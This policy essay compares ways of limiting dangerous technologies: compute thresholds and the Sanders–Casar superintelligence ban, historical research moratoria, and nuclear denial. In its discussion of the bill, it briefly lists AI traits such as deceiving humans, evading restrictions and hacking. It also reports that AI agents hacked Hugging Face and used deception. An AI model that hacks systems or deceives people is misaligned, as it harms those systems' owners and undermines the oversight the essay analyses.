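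Even honest testers can measure a system's capabilities only once it exists, when part of the danger may already be present, and they can miss abilities that a better-designed test would have revealed. Regulators therefore often use a stand-in they can measure earlier, usually the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which developers can estimate before training starts.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models have duties such as testing them, reducing serious risks and reporting incidents, but the Act does not forbid the models. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can designate models below the threshold and can change the threshold.

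Others would use such numbers to stop development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training, while people keep access to current, safe AI applications. The coalition would check compliance by tracking AI chips and their use. It would also prohibit research towards superintelligence.

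### How a fixed computing cap drifts

A computing threshold is only as good as the link between computation and capability, and that link changes as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Suppose that training efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year. A developer who stays exactly at a fixed cap *C* can then, after *t* years, train a model that would have needed

*C* × *g*^*t*

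operations with the methods in use when the cap was set. This is the "effective" computation that the cap permits.

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months). That makes *g* about 2.8. Progress may have sped up since. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's figure is not an estimate of *g*, because it measures capability at one company, which can improve through more computation as well as better methods. The last row below shows what would follow if efficiency gains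 had sped up by the same factor.

| Halving time | *g* | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months (slow end) | 1.8 | 1.8 times the cap | 3.3 times | 5.9 times |
| 8 months (central estimate) | 2.8 | 2.8 times | 8 times | 23 times |
| 5 months (fast end) | 5.3 | 5.3 times | 28 times | 147 times |
| 4 months (if the central pace doubled) | 8 | 8 times | 64 times | 512 times |

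On the central estimate, after three years a cap of 10^25 operations would permit a model equivalent to one trained with 2.3 × 10^26 operations at the start. To keep the cap as strict as it was originally, regulators would have to lower it to about 4.4 × 10^23 operations. On the fastest assumption, they would have to lower it to about 2 × 10^22, an amount of computation that many more developers could afford.

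The table may overstate the drift, because researchers often need large experiments to find and prove new methods, and a cap would make those experiments illegal. A ban on research towards superintelligence, like the one in the treaty proposal, could lower *g* further. But the table may also understate the drift, because people can make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools or more computation when it answers.

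A fixed threshold that triggers duties can cover too many models as well as too few. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, which would already put it over the EU's threshold. As computation gets cheaper, ordinary models will increasingly cross that threshold, and more dangerous ones may become possible below it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence and the Sanders–Casar bill

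Two recent proposals target superintelligence, the highest AI capability. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In March 2026 Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted its central demand in a draft bill against new AI data centres. On 23 September 2026 he and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which goes much further than the Statement.

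| | The Statement | The bill |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence means | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | AI that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
| Prohibited | Developing it | Developing or deploying it; also developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any "precursor" trait |
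| Less capable AI | Not covered | A pause on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations; afterwards, developers and sellers need a federal charter |
| Duration | Until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" | Permanent for superintelligence; the pause ends once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and has set rules |
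| Means | A public appeal | A federal law, with up to 20 years in prison |

The Statement calls for a "prohibition" but gives conditions for lifting it, which makes it a moratorium. The bill would ban superintelligence and place a moratorium on other advanced systems, followed by restrictions. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, thinks that a temporary pause may be needed, perhaps for years, but that a permanent ban by one country goes too far.

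The sponsors seem to have found it hard to define superintelligence. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined it to include any system that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A chatbot as good as an ordinary person at translation, arithmetic and exam questions might have qualified. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill as introduced requires a system to beat human performance in most domains. That definition is narrower, but still wider than the Statement's, which refers to "essentially all" tasks.

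Neither definition gives much warning, because only a finished system can be shown to be superintelligent. The list of precursor traits is meant to solve this problem. Reason reports that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Under the bill, a system with any one of these traits is illegal.

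Reason's Del Schlangen objects that this would outlaw the leading companies' existing systems. His best evidence is the sponsors' September statement that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". People could argue about whether doubling the pace of research "greatly" accelerates it, but "automate" has no such qualifier. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

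Schlangen is right about the wording. The agents that hacked Hugging Face showed at least two of the traits, hacking and deception, and a company would break the law merely by keeping such a model.

Whether this is a flaw depends on how dangerous today's systems are. Sanders argues that the companies' leaders admit they are losing control and that letting them go further would be irresponsible. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher who also supports the bill, because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". For someone with this view, a law that left existing systems alone would come too late.

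But that defence fits poorly with the bill's other provisions. The pause on advanced systems is temporary, and charters are supposed to follow it. If most advanced models already have a precursor trait, the permanent prohibition would apply to them first, leaving the department few systems to charter. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Those breakthroughs may well depend on models that can write research software, and such models can also speed up AI research.

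The traits would work better if each had a threshold. Almost any capable model can deceive someone, and a chemistry textbook gives some help to a person designing a weapon. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is more useful because it specifies who gets the help and how much difference it makes. For AI research, a law could set the threshold at a measured speed-up, such as twice the earlier pace. METR's estimate suggests that someone could measure this, but only after the speed-up had happened.

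### Testing a line before adopting it

A good definition of what to restrict covers few harmless activities, misses few dangerous ones and relies on a test that people can run before the danger exists. Legislators could check a draft against all three criteria before voting. They could apply it to systems in ordinary use, such as translation programs, coding assistants and models that design drugs, and count how many would become illegal. They could also apply it to past incidents to see whether, and at what point, it would have stopped them.

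The following judgements are rough, but they show how the lines compare:

| Line | Harmless activities caught | Dangerous ones missed | Earliest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nanotechnology | Very many | Few, unless the work goes underground | Before research begins |
| Machines that replicate in the wild | Few | Those that gain the ability by accident | When someone draws up a design |
| The uses in Article 5 | Few | Accidents and disguised purposes | When someone chooses a use |
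| A fixed 10^25 operations | More each year | More each year | Before training |
| Company capability thresholds | Few, if the tests are good | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out | During training |
| The bill's precursor traits | Many | Few | During training |

The Foresight guideline does best, largely because the capability it restricts, self-replication in the wild, is dangerous, rarely useful and visible in a design. No known AI capability has all three traits. For example, the ability to write good software is much of what makes a model valuable, but it also does much to enable the model to hack computers or improve other models.

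One way around this is to use a computing threshold to identify early which developers must submit to tests, and a capability threshold to determine which of them must stop. The EU AI Act already uses a computing threshold in this way, since crossing 10^25 operations leads to an obligation to evaluate the model. A threshold that only triggers tests can be set low enough to allow for several years of drift, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses it only has to evaluate the model, not abandon the project.

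## The case for temporary, conditional pauses

It is hard to set limits on dangerous research before anyone knows how dangerous it is. One way to deal with this is a moratorium, in which people stop the activity for a while, study the risks or agree on rules, and then decide whether to resume. In Roman law the word meant an emperor's permission to pay a debt late, and it still implies that the matter is only postponed.

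### What a moratorium has to specify

Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, describe a moratorium by its scope, its actors (those who adopt it and those it binds) and its termination conditions. These conditions could include an event, such as a set rise in global temperature, and a decision rule, such as a majority vote at an annual meeting.

Some moratoria set several conditions under which they can end. In 1991 the countries that govern Antarctica suspended mining there, and after fifty years they may hold a conference to review the suspension. The United States also insisted on an exit clause. If proposed mining rules do not take effect within three years, any country may withdraw and start mining two years later.

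If nobody makes a decision, some moratoria lapse and others continue. Legislatures and international conferences often fail to agree, so this default can matter more than the stated conditions.

### Three reasons to pause

Before 2016, no study had compared more than two moratoria. Herzog and Parson compared twelve and sorted them by purpose. Seven were from diplomacy and five from biomedical science and its applications.

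| Type | Why people want a pause | Who supports it | What has to happen during it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-management | The activity may cause serious harm that nobody understands well | Outsiders, and often the people who do the work | Research, risk assessment and the design of controls |
| Principled-conflict | Some opponents think the activity is wrong whatever its consequences | Outsiders, usually acting through a government | Continued political argument |
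| Bargaining | The parties want a deal, and one party's tempting act could wreck it | The negotiating parties themselves | Negotiation |

The pause on oil drilling along the US-Mexico boundary in the Gulf of Mexico is an example of a bargaining moratorium. By the 1990s, American companies could drill in the deepest part of the Gulf, but Mexico's state oil company could not. Mexico feared that wells on the American side would drain reservoirs that crossed the border. In a 2000 treaty, the two countries divided the area and agreed not to drill within 1.4 nautical miles of the new boundary for ten years, which they later extended to 2014. In 2012 they agreed on rules for developing the shared reservoirs, and two years later the United States began issuing leases. The pause only delayed the Americans, and it probably made Mexico more willing to ratify the treaty.

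Conflicts over principle are rarely only about principle, because opponents of an activity usually need allies who worry about its risks. The only pure case among the twelve is the limits on US government funding for fetal research. The dispute over dumping low-level radioactive waste at sea is more typical, with objections based on both principle and risk. In 1983 governments adopted a voluntary pause until experts had assessed the danger. The experts reached no conclusion in 1985, so the governments extended the pause indefinitely and appointed another panel, which worked for six years and found no evidence of significant harm. The assessment was the official reason for the pause, but it had little effect on the outcome. By the time the panel finished, most governments had turned against dumping, largely under public pressure, and in 1993 they banned it.

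The study cannot show how often moratoria succeed, because Herzog and Parson chose only moratoria that were adopted and heavily debated. Five of the twelve also fit more than one type. But the typology explains why people argue about whether a particular pause has worked, since someone who wanted a risk assessment will judge the same result differently from someone who wanted a ban.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974-75

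The best-known success is a risk-management moratorium that scientists imposed on themselves. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biologist Paul Berg, told a summer course about a plan to splice DNA from a monkey virus into a virus that infects bacteria, and then put the combined DNA into bacteria. Robert Pollack, a scientist there, worried that the bacteria might copy and spread harmful genes. He called Berg to talk him out of the experiment, and Berg dropped it. By 1973 other researchers had made gene splicing work in bacteria, and scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy appointed a committee chaired by Berg.

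In July 1974 the committee asked scientists around the world to put off two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. This condition for ending the pause was as vague as many that critics complain about today. But the committee also called for an international meeting, so people would have to decide at a set time and place.

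About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each level with safety measures, many of which came from laboratories that already handled infectious organisms. Over the objections of a minority, they ended the pause after seven months for everything except work with DNA from highly dangerous organisms and experiments using more than 10 litres of culture. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 and began revising them within months, as evidence grew that the scientists had overestimated the risks.

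*Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper Cook-Deegan wrote in 1997 for President Clinton's bioethics commission, reports that nobody is known to have broken the pause, although some researchers had thought it unnecessary. The known violations came later, under the guidelines. In 1977 a San Francisco laboratory cloned the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene to be cloned, using a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. The researcher, who had apparently misunderstood the rules, destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified but less safe carrier. Cook-Deegan thinks scientists were willing to "hold position for a few laps under the caution flag" but would have resisted a permanent limit.

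Millions of experiments since then have caused no hazardous incident. That means nobody can say whether the pause prevented any harm, although the scientists of 1974 could not have known this. They also had advantages that other fields lack:

- They could study the main danger, an escape from the laboratory, without doing the suspended experiments.
- Suitable controls already existed and needed only adapting.
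- They had a strong interest in writing their own rules before Congress wrote stricter ones.

The scientists at Asilomar dealt with accidents and did not try to control deliberate misuse, which would have been much harder.

### The virus pauses of 2012, 2014 and 2025

Virologists tried to repeat this success after the uproar over the two bird flu papers. In January 2012, a group of 39 leading flu researchers announced a sixty-day halt to "gain-of-function" research on the H5N1 virus. Such research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading between mammals. In March they extended the halt indefinitely, and early in 2013 they ended it in countries that had approved guidelines.

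This pause resembled the 1974 one in form, but the researchers' first stated aim was to explain the benefits of their work, followed by describing their safety measures and letting governments review their policies. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson called the pause "an academic exercise of self-justification". When the researchers ended it, nobody had finished the risk assessment that the NIH had called for, and most countries, including the United States, had no specific rules.

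The pause kept researchers in control only briefly. In 2014 several American government laboratories had safety lapses, and that October the Obama administration suspended funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It also asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily. The suspension affected only about two dozen experiments, but some researchers said it endangered routine work on seasonal flu vaccines.

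This time the suspension would end when the government adopted a new federal policy. Officials expected that to take about a year, but it took more than three. The NIH lifted the suspension on 19 December 2017, when the government adopted a framework for reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them.

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension. It covered "dangerous gain-of-function research" on any infectious agent or toxin, not just the three kinds of virus in the earlier pause. The order ended federal funding for such work in China and other "countries of concern" and gave no condition for restoring it, which makes that part a ban. It suspended other federally funded research of this kind at least until the government replaced its policy on risky biological research. The new policy was due within 120 days, but the government missed that deadline in September 2025.

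The delays of 2014 and 2025 have the same cause. Officials set a deadline for finishing a policy but no date for ending the pause. They faced few consequences for missing the deadline, while researchers had to keep waiting. If the pause had been set to lapse even without a new policy, officials would have had more reason to finish on time, but dangerous work could also have resumed without new safeguards.

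### Cloning and the politics of compromise

A moratorium can also attract people who could not agree on anything else. In 2002 the bioethics council that advised President George W. Bush considered two uses of human cloning. All its members who took a position wanted to ban cloning to produce children. They disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research, which destroys the embryos. President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002) records the members' own views on research cloning separately from the policies they recommended:

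| | Permit with regulation | Moratorium | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' own views | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Policy they recommended | 7 | 10 | 0 |

One further member took no position, according to PBS NewsHour's *President's Council Rejects Complete Cloning Ban* (2002). A moratorium was the first choice of only three members, but it won a majority because everyone who wanted a ban supported it. Walen (2002) confirms in *Cloning for Research and Therapy, Not to Produce Children* that seven of the ten who backed the moratorium thought research cloning should ultimately be banned.

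The ten members proposed that the moratorium last four years and lapse if Congress took no further action, which distinguished it from a permanent ban. Congress had often failed to agree on cloning, so the automatic expiry was a real concession to the moratorium's opponents.

The majority made a good argument that a moratorium would give supporters of the research a reason to help write regulations, because they would need regulations in order to resume. They had little reason to help as long as the research could go ahead. The majority also hoped that four years of animal experiments would show whether cloned embryos offered anything that other sources of stem cells did not.

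The minority replied that uncertainty about the research "can only be overcome by doing the research". They thought work on animals could not provide the necessary knowledge of human diseases, however long scientists waited. If so, Congress would have faced the same question four years later with little new evidence. The minority was probably right about human diseases, though animal studies could still have shown whether the basic idea worked. The same difficulty arises whenever a pause covers the research that might justify ending it.

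Congress passed neither proposal. It did not even ban cloning to produce children, which nearly everyone opposed, because the two sides would not agree to that ban without also settling whether to allow cloning for research.

### "A ban I don't want to call a ban"

The main objection to moratoria is that many are not really temporary. Cook-Deegan distinguishes true pauses, such as the one on recombinant DNA, from cases where "moratorium" means "a ban I don't want to call a ban". A government can impose such a ban by setting conditions that nobody can meet, or that are so vague that nobody can prove they have been met.

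The usual example of a temporary pause is germ-line gene therapy, which changes DNA in a way that children inherit. In the 1980s the NIH committee that reviewed gene therapy announced that it "will not at present entertain" proposals for it. The committee did not say what would change its mind. Cook-Deegan accepted that this was a ban in practice, but he liked the wording because the committee could reopen the question with an announcement, whereas Germany had made the procedure a crime and would have to change the law.

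He was thinking of a treatment for mitochondrial disease. Mitochondria, small structures inside cells, have a few genes of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. Some women carry mutations in these genes that cause serious disease. In 1995 researchers proposed removing the nucleus from a donor's egg and replacing it with the nucleus from such a woman's egg. The child would have the parents' main genes and the donor's healthy mitochondria, and a daughter would pass those mitochondria on to her own children. This counts as a germ-line change, although most people who opposed such changes did not have this kind in mind.

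Cook-Deegan expected the American wording to make it easier to allow the treatment than a statute would, but the opposite happened. He thought British law probably ruled the treatment out, but Parliament voted to allow it in 2015, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight babies. In the United States, Congress added a provision to a spending law in late 2015 that stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would make heritable changes to human embryos, and it has renewed the provision repeatedly. The words "at present" did not require anyone to revisit the question, whereas Britain had a licensing authority that reviewed the evidence and a parliament willing to vote on one specific technique.

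Just Security's *Why a Global “Moratorium” on Solar Radiation Management Deployment* generalizes the objection, arguing that people tend to treat moratoria as stricter than their terms, and that a pause could last indefinitely because states would struggle to agree on when to end it. Its main historical example is commercial whaling. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission set all commercial catch limits to zero until it had reassessed whale stocks. Its scientists reported in 1990 that whalers could safely hunt some stocks, but the members kept the limits at zero, making the pause a ban in practice.

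This is partly because the Commission can change catch limits only by a three-quarters majority. Opponents of whaling reached that threshold when they won the vote to stop it by 25 out of 32, not counting abstentions. Since then, they have needed only a little more than 25 per cent of the votes to block its return.

In four of Herzog and Parson's twelve cases, however, the activity resumed under new rules. These were recombinant DNA research, flu research, drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, and approvals of genetically modified crops in the European Union. The dumping pause became a ban, and most of the other seven were still in force in some form in 2016. Moratoria do tend to last, then, but some last because the parties are content with them. The freeze on new territorial claims in Antarctica, for example, has allowed countries to do research there for decades without fighting over who owns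 the land.

In three of the four cases that ended, the people who wrote the new rules mostly wanted the activity to resume. The crop approvals are a partial exception, because European governments were deeply divided. In the whaling case, the countries that could end the pause included those most opposed to whaling. Someone deciding whether to accept a moratorium should therefore ask who will be able to end it, as well as what its conditions are.

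Just Security also argues that a moratorium may bind only people who were already behaving responsibly. States that want to keep their options open can refuse to join, insist on weak terms or cheat. The dumping case supports this argument. In October 1993 Russia openly dumped hundreds of tons of radioactive waste in the Sea of Japan, and its environment minister pointed out that the pause was voluntary and Russia had not joined it. The recombinant DNA case is evidence against it, since even the doubters complied.

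The article recommends spreading an informal norm that deploying solar geoengineering would be premature. However, it concedes that this norm, like a moratorium, would not stop an irresponsible state, so that argument gives no reason to prefer the norm. A better reason is that a norm requires no negotiation and can develop immediately.

### Reassurance and room for research

Defenders of moratoria argue that pausing the most frightening use of a technology can make it easier to study on a small scale. Many people oppose research on solar geoengineering because they expect it to lead to deployment without a proper decision. If governments have promised not to deploy the technology, a small experiment may seem less threatening.

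Parson makes this argument in Legal Planet's *The Overshoot Commission Addresses Geoengineering*. He advised the Commission's secretariat, so he is not a neutral observer, but he is right that the proposed experiments are far smaller than the use people fear. One widely criticised plan, never carried out, would release about one kilogram of sulphur from a balloon. Parson and the physicist David Keith have suggested a moratorium on anything above a high threshold, while allowing research below a much lower one. People could decide later how to treat anything in between.

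The evidence that such pauses work is thin. The recombinant DNA pause calmed scientists enough for research to resume, but angry public debates continued for years, and Congress considered 16 bills to regulate the work. In geoengineering, the 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity made an exception for small studies, but British researchers still cancelled a plan to spray water from a balloon in 2012, after complaints about public consultation and conflicts of interest. The geoengineering case is a weak test, since no country had adopted the moratorium the decision suggested.

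A pause on deployment can reassure people who fear deployment, but it offers little to those who think even studying the technology is wrong or that research creates vested interests later governments cannot resist. Supporters of the proposed Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, for instance, also want to stop outdoor experiments and public research funding. Just Security adds that the word "moratorium" can make an activity sound undesirable, which might discourage funders and push research out of public view.

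### Solar geoengineering and the six-month AI pause

Comparing recent proposals against the three elements shows how much they leave open. The table covers solar geoengineering proposals and the March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute and thousands of signatories asked for a pause in AI development.

| Proposal | Scope | Actors | What would end it | Left unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
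| Biodiversity convention, 2010 | Geoengineering that may affect biodiversity, except small studies | An invitation to governments, with no legal force | Good enough science, risk assessment and regulation | Who judges whether these are good enough |
| Climate Overshoot Commission, 2023 | Anything that risks "significant transboundary harm" | Governments that choose to adopt it | Enough knowledge and an adequate system of governance | How much knowledge, who decides and when |
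| EU advisers, 2024: moratorium in the EU | Deployment and large experiments | The European Union | Scientific and political consensus | What counts as consensus |
| EU advisers, 2024: global agreement | Deployment and large experiments | States and private bodies | No condition given | The whole of the ending |
| AI letter, 2023 | Training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | All AI laboratories, or governments if they refuse | At least six months | How to measure power, and what happens after six months |

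The Overshoot Commission was the most careful about scope. Its limit is based on an old principle of international law that states must not harm other states' environments. The limit applies whatever the purpose, so nobody could avoid it by calling a large intervention an experiment. Governments that adopted it would also apply it to their own citizens and companies abroad. People could still argue about what counts as "significant" harm, but courts and diplomats have experience with the term.

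The Commission was much less careful about how the pause would end. Parson defends this by arguing that nobody can say in advance how much knowledge or governance would be enough, and he doubts that a time limit would be realistic. He and Herzog came closer to a solution in 2016, when they suggested an initial term of perhaps ten years that could be extended on revised terms. Governments would then only need to meet and decide, as the scientists did at Asilomar, and nobody would have to define "enough" now.

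SRM360 reports that the European Commission is still reviewing its advisers' recommendations. The "consensus" required to lift the moratorium would be hard to reach in a union of 27 countries. If it means that everyone must agree, the rule is even stricter than the whaling commission's, because a single opponent could keep the moratorium in force.

The AI letter had the opposite problem. It set a date but gave very little basis for deciding what should happen afterward. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the six months to develop shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would check. But six months was a minimum, and the signatories did not say whether the pause should continue if the protocols were not ready. The institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence set conditions for lifting its prohibition but no date.

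The scope was also unclear. OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, and a laboratory might have trained a smaller model with better methods and disputed whether it was "more powerful". The letter left other AI research alone, so people could have kept studying existing models during the pause. They might not have learned enough about stronger models this way, and the bioethics council was divided over the same question about animal experiments.

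The proposed six-month AI pause was close in length to the seven-month recombinant DNA pause, but the biologists could borrow controls from laboratories that handled dangerous germs. AI developers had no comparable tested controls to adapt, so six months was probably too short. The letter also lacked support from the people whose work it would have stopped. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the leading laboratories did not agree to a pause, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced a new AI company that July. Berg's committee, by contrast, consisted of leading scientists from the field, some of whom would have to give up their own experiments.

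## Restraining oneself or denying the technology to others

Paul Berg's committee asked biologists to put off experiments that some of its own members wanted to do. Governments more often try to keep a technology from others. In 1954 the United States prohibited a company in occupied Germany from selling gas centrifuges to Brazil, according to the National Security Archive (2015), which publishes declassified documents. A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gas form to concentrate the isotope that bombs and most reactors need. These machines had so little capacity that Brazil would have needed many years to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The United States continued to build its own nuclear weapons after the ban.

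Self-restraint means that a party decides to go without a technology itself, as Sweden did when it gave up its plans for a nuclear bomb. Denial means that one party stops another from having a technology, which the first party may well keep. Maas's catalogue of past restraint includes cases that outsiders imposed, and those are poor evidence that anyone can hold back from something they want.

Many cases combine self-restraint with denial to others. A supplier that refuses a sale gives up the revenue, so it restrains itself as a seller while denying the technology to the buyer. A state may renounce a weapon because an ally threatens to withdraw its protection. The state makes the decision and goes without the weapon, but it does so under pressure from the ally. A treaty can also combine both forms if some members give up a weapon and others promise not to supply it.

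### What each side gives up under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the main example of such a combination. It divides its members by date. A nuclear-weapon state is one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from the UN's disarmament office, has the full text. Four articles contain most of the bargain:

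| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| I | Must not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a state without them to get them | No duty |
| II | No duty | Must not make, acquire or receive nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
| IV | Keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and must help others to use it | The same |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | The same |

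Under Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, which is self-restraint and by far the largest sacrifice in the treaty. Article I mostly denies the technology to others. The nuclear-weapon states give up the option of arming their allies with nuclear weapons, but they keep their own and can still help one another, because the ban on assistance covers only help to states without nuclear weapons.

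Article IV compensates the states that renounce the bomb, but it also makes their promise harder to check. Plants that enrich uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs. Reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, has both civilian and military uses. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) quotes a description of Article IV as a "giant loophole". Article III partly closes it. States without nuclear weapons must accept inspections, and no member may export nuclear material or specially designed equipment to them for peaceful purposes unless inspectors can track the material.

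Article VI requires members to negotiate, but sets no deadline and does not oblige them to agree on anything. States without the bomb once had some leverage, because members had to decide after 25 years whether to renew the treaty. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Any state can still leave on three months' notice, but states without the bomb can no longer make renewal depend on disarmament.

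### What denial can and cannot do

One advantage of denial is that it needs only the suppliers to agree, not the state that goes without. Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control is more feasible when fewer countries have to agree. For example, Miller counted 31 countries with working nuclear power programmes in 2017, but only twelve that made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Eleven of those twelve belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for nuclear exports. In 1992 the group began requiring buyers to accept inspections at all their nuclear facilities, though it exempted India in 2008.

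Denial can also delay a technology long enough for the government seeking it to fall or change its mind. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* recounts a 1960 estimate by American officials that countries with little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt, would take about eight years to develop centrifuges and would need help from a more advanced country.

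However, denial is unequal, and the states that go without can see that the deniers have kept the technology. The resentment this causes matters because a state can respond by making the technology itself. Pakistan was developing both reprocessing and enrichment in the 1970s when the United States pressed other countries not to help it with reprocessing. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* suggests that Pakistan may have concentrated on enrichment for this reason. The metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan had gained access to European designs for enrichment centrifuges while working for a Dutch contractor.

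States that make a technology themselves can also hide it better. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enrichment, largely without outsiders noticing. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme there and thought Iraq's prospects depended on a foreign supplier providing a large reactor. Miller writes that Iraq was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapon by the Gulf War of 1990-91.

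The broadest evidence against denial comes from Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer and former State Department adviser. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argued that nearly any state could now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Fourteen countries had succeeded with few people and modest equipment, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Kemp concluded that the technological barrier was real at first but faded in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing improved.

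American officials had long suspected this. In a report later declassified and published by the National Security Archive, a contractor wrote that it "would not be too difficult" to build a small secret centrifuge plant for a few weapons. But the contractor thought a less developed country would need outside help to do it quickly.

This qualification is important because the states that caused most alarm did get help. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, traced the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Those governments would have had less reason to buy centrifuges if they could have built them just as quickly at home. The leak shows that the controls failed, but also that the technology they protected was worth having.

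Kemp does not want to abolish export controls either. He thinks they still hold back better centrifuges and other routes to the bomb, and make it harder for states that cannot run a research programme well, such as Libya and possibly Iraq. His main point is that most countries able to build weapons have chosen not to. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that governments should work on the reasons states want the bomb, such as threats to their security and the status it brings.

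### Whether civil nuclear aid leads to weapons

If peaceful nuclear help leads to bombs, suppliers should deny much more than weapons technology. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, examined more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete it, especially if they also faced a security threat. This held even for help that looks innocuous, such as training scientists.

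Miller looked only at power reactors and reached a different conclusion. Between 1954 and 2000, a country without a working power reactor had a 0.25 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in any given year, and a country with one had a 0.17 per cent chance. When he also counted reactors under construction, countries with reactors had the higher chance, at 0.51 per cent compared with 0.20 per cent, but the higher figure comes from only about four programmes in 780 country-years. After he controlled for wealth and industry, countries with reactors built or under construction had 40 per cent higher odds of starting a programme, a difference that was not statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

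Countries with nuclear energy programmes were not much more likely to succeed in building a bomb. Of the nine that had one while pursuing weapons after 1954, four succeeded, compared with three of the eight that had none. Counting North Korea as having an energy programme would widen the gap to 50 per cent against about 29 per cent, so these figures are weak evidence.

The two studies can both be right. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never started building a reactor. A few trained physicists with a research reactor may also be more useful to a secret weapons programme than a commercial power station under inspection. And a government that already wants a bomb may seek such agreements, in which case they would be partly a result of its interest in weapons.

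Miller's explanation is that supplying a technology gives the seller leverage over the buyer. Reactors attract scrutiny from inspectors and foreign intelligence services, and a country that depends on imported fuel has more to lose from sanctions. If he is right, the best policy is to sell reactors and fuel but refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants. This works only while the supplier has customers. In a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Miller warned that the decline of the American nuclear industry was eroding this leverage.

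### South Korea and Taiwan

The United States used this leverage on two of its allies. South Korea began a weapons programme in the early 1970s, as the United States was withdrawing some of its troops, and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials threatened to withhold support for its power reactors and hinted that the alliance was at risk. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976.

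Taiwan started work on nuclear weapons after China's first nuclear test in 1964, and had a research reactor from Canada well suited to making plutonium. In 1976 it promised the United States that it would not reprocess fuel, but the weapons work continued. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, defected to the United States with evidence of the work. The United States demanded that Taiwan close the reactor, and Taiwan complied.

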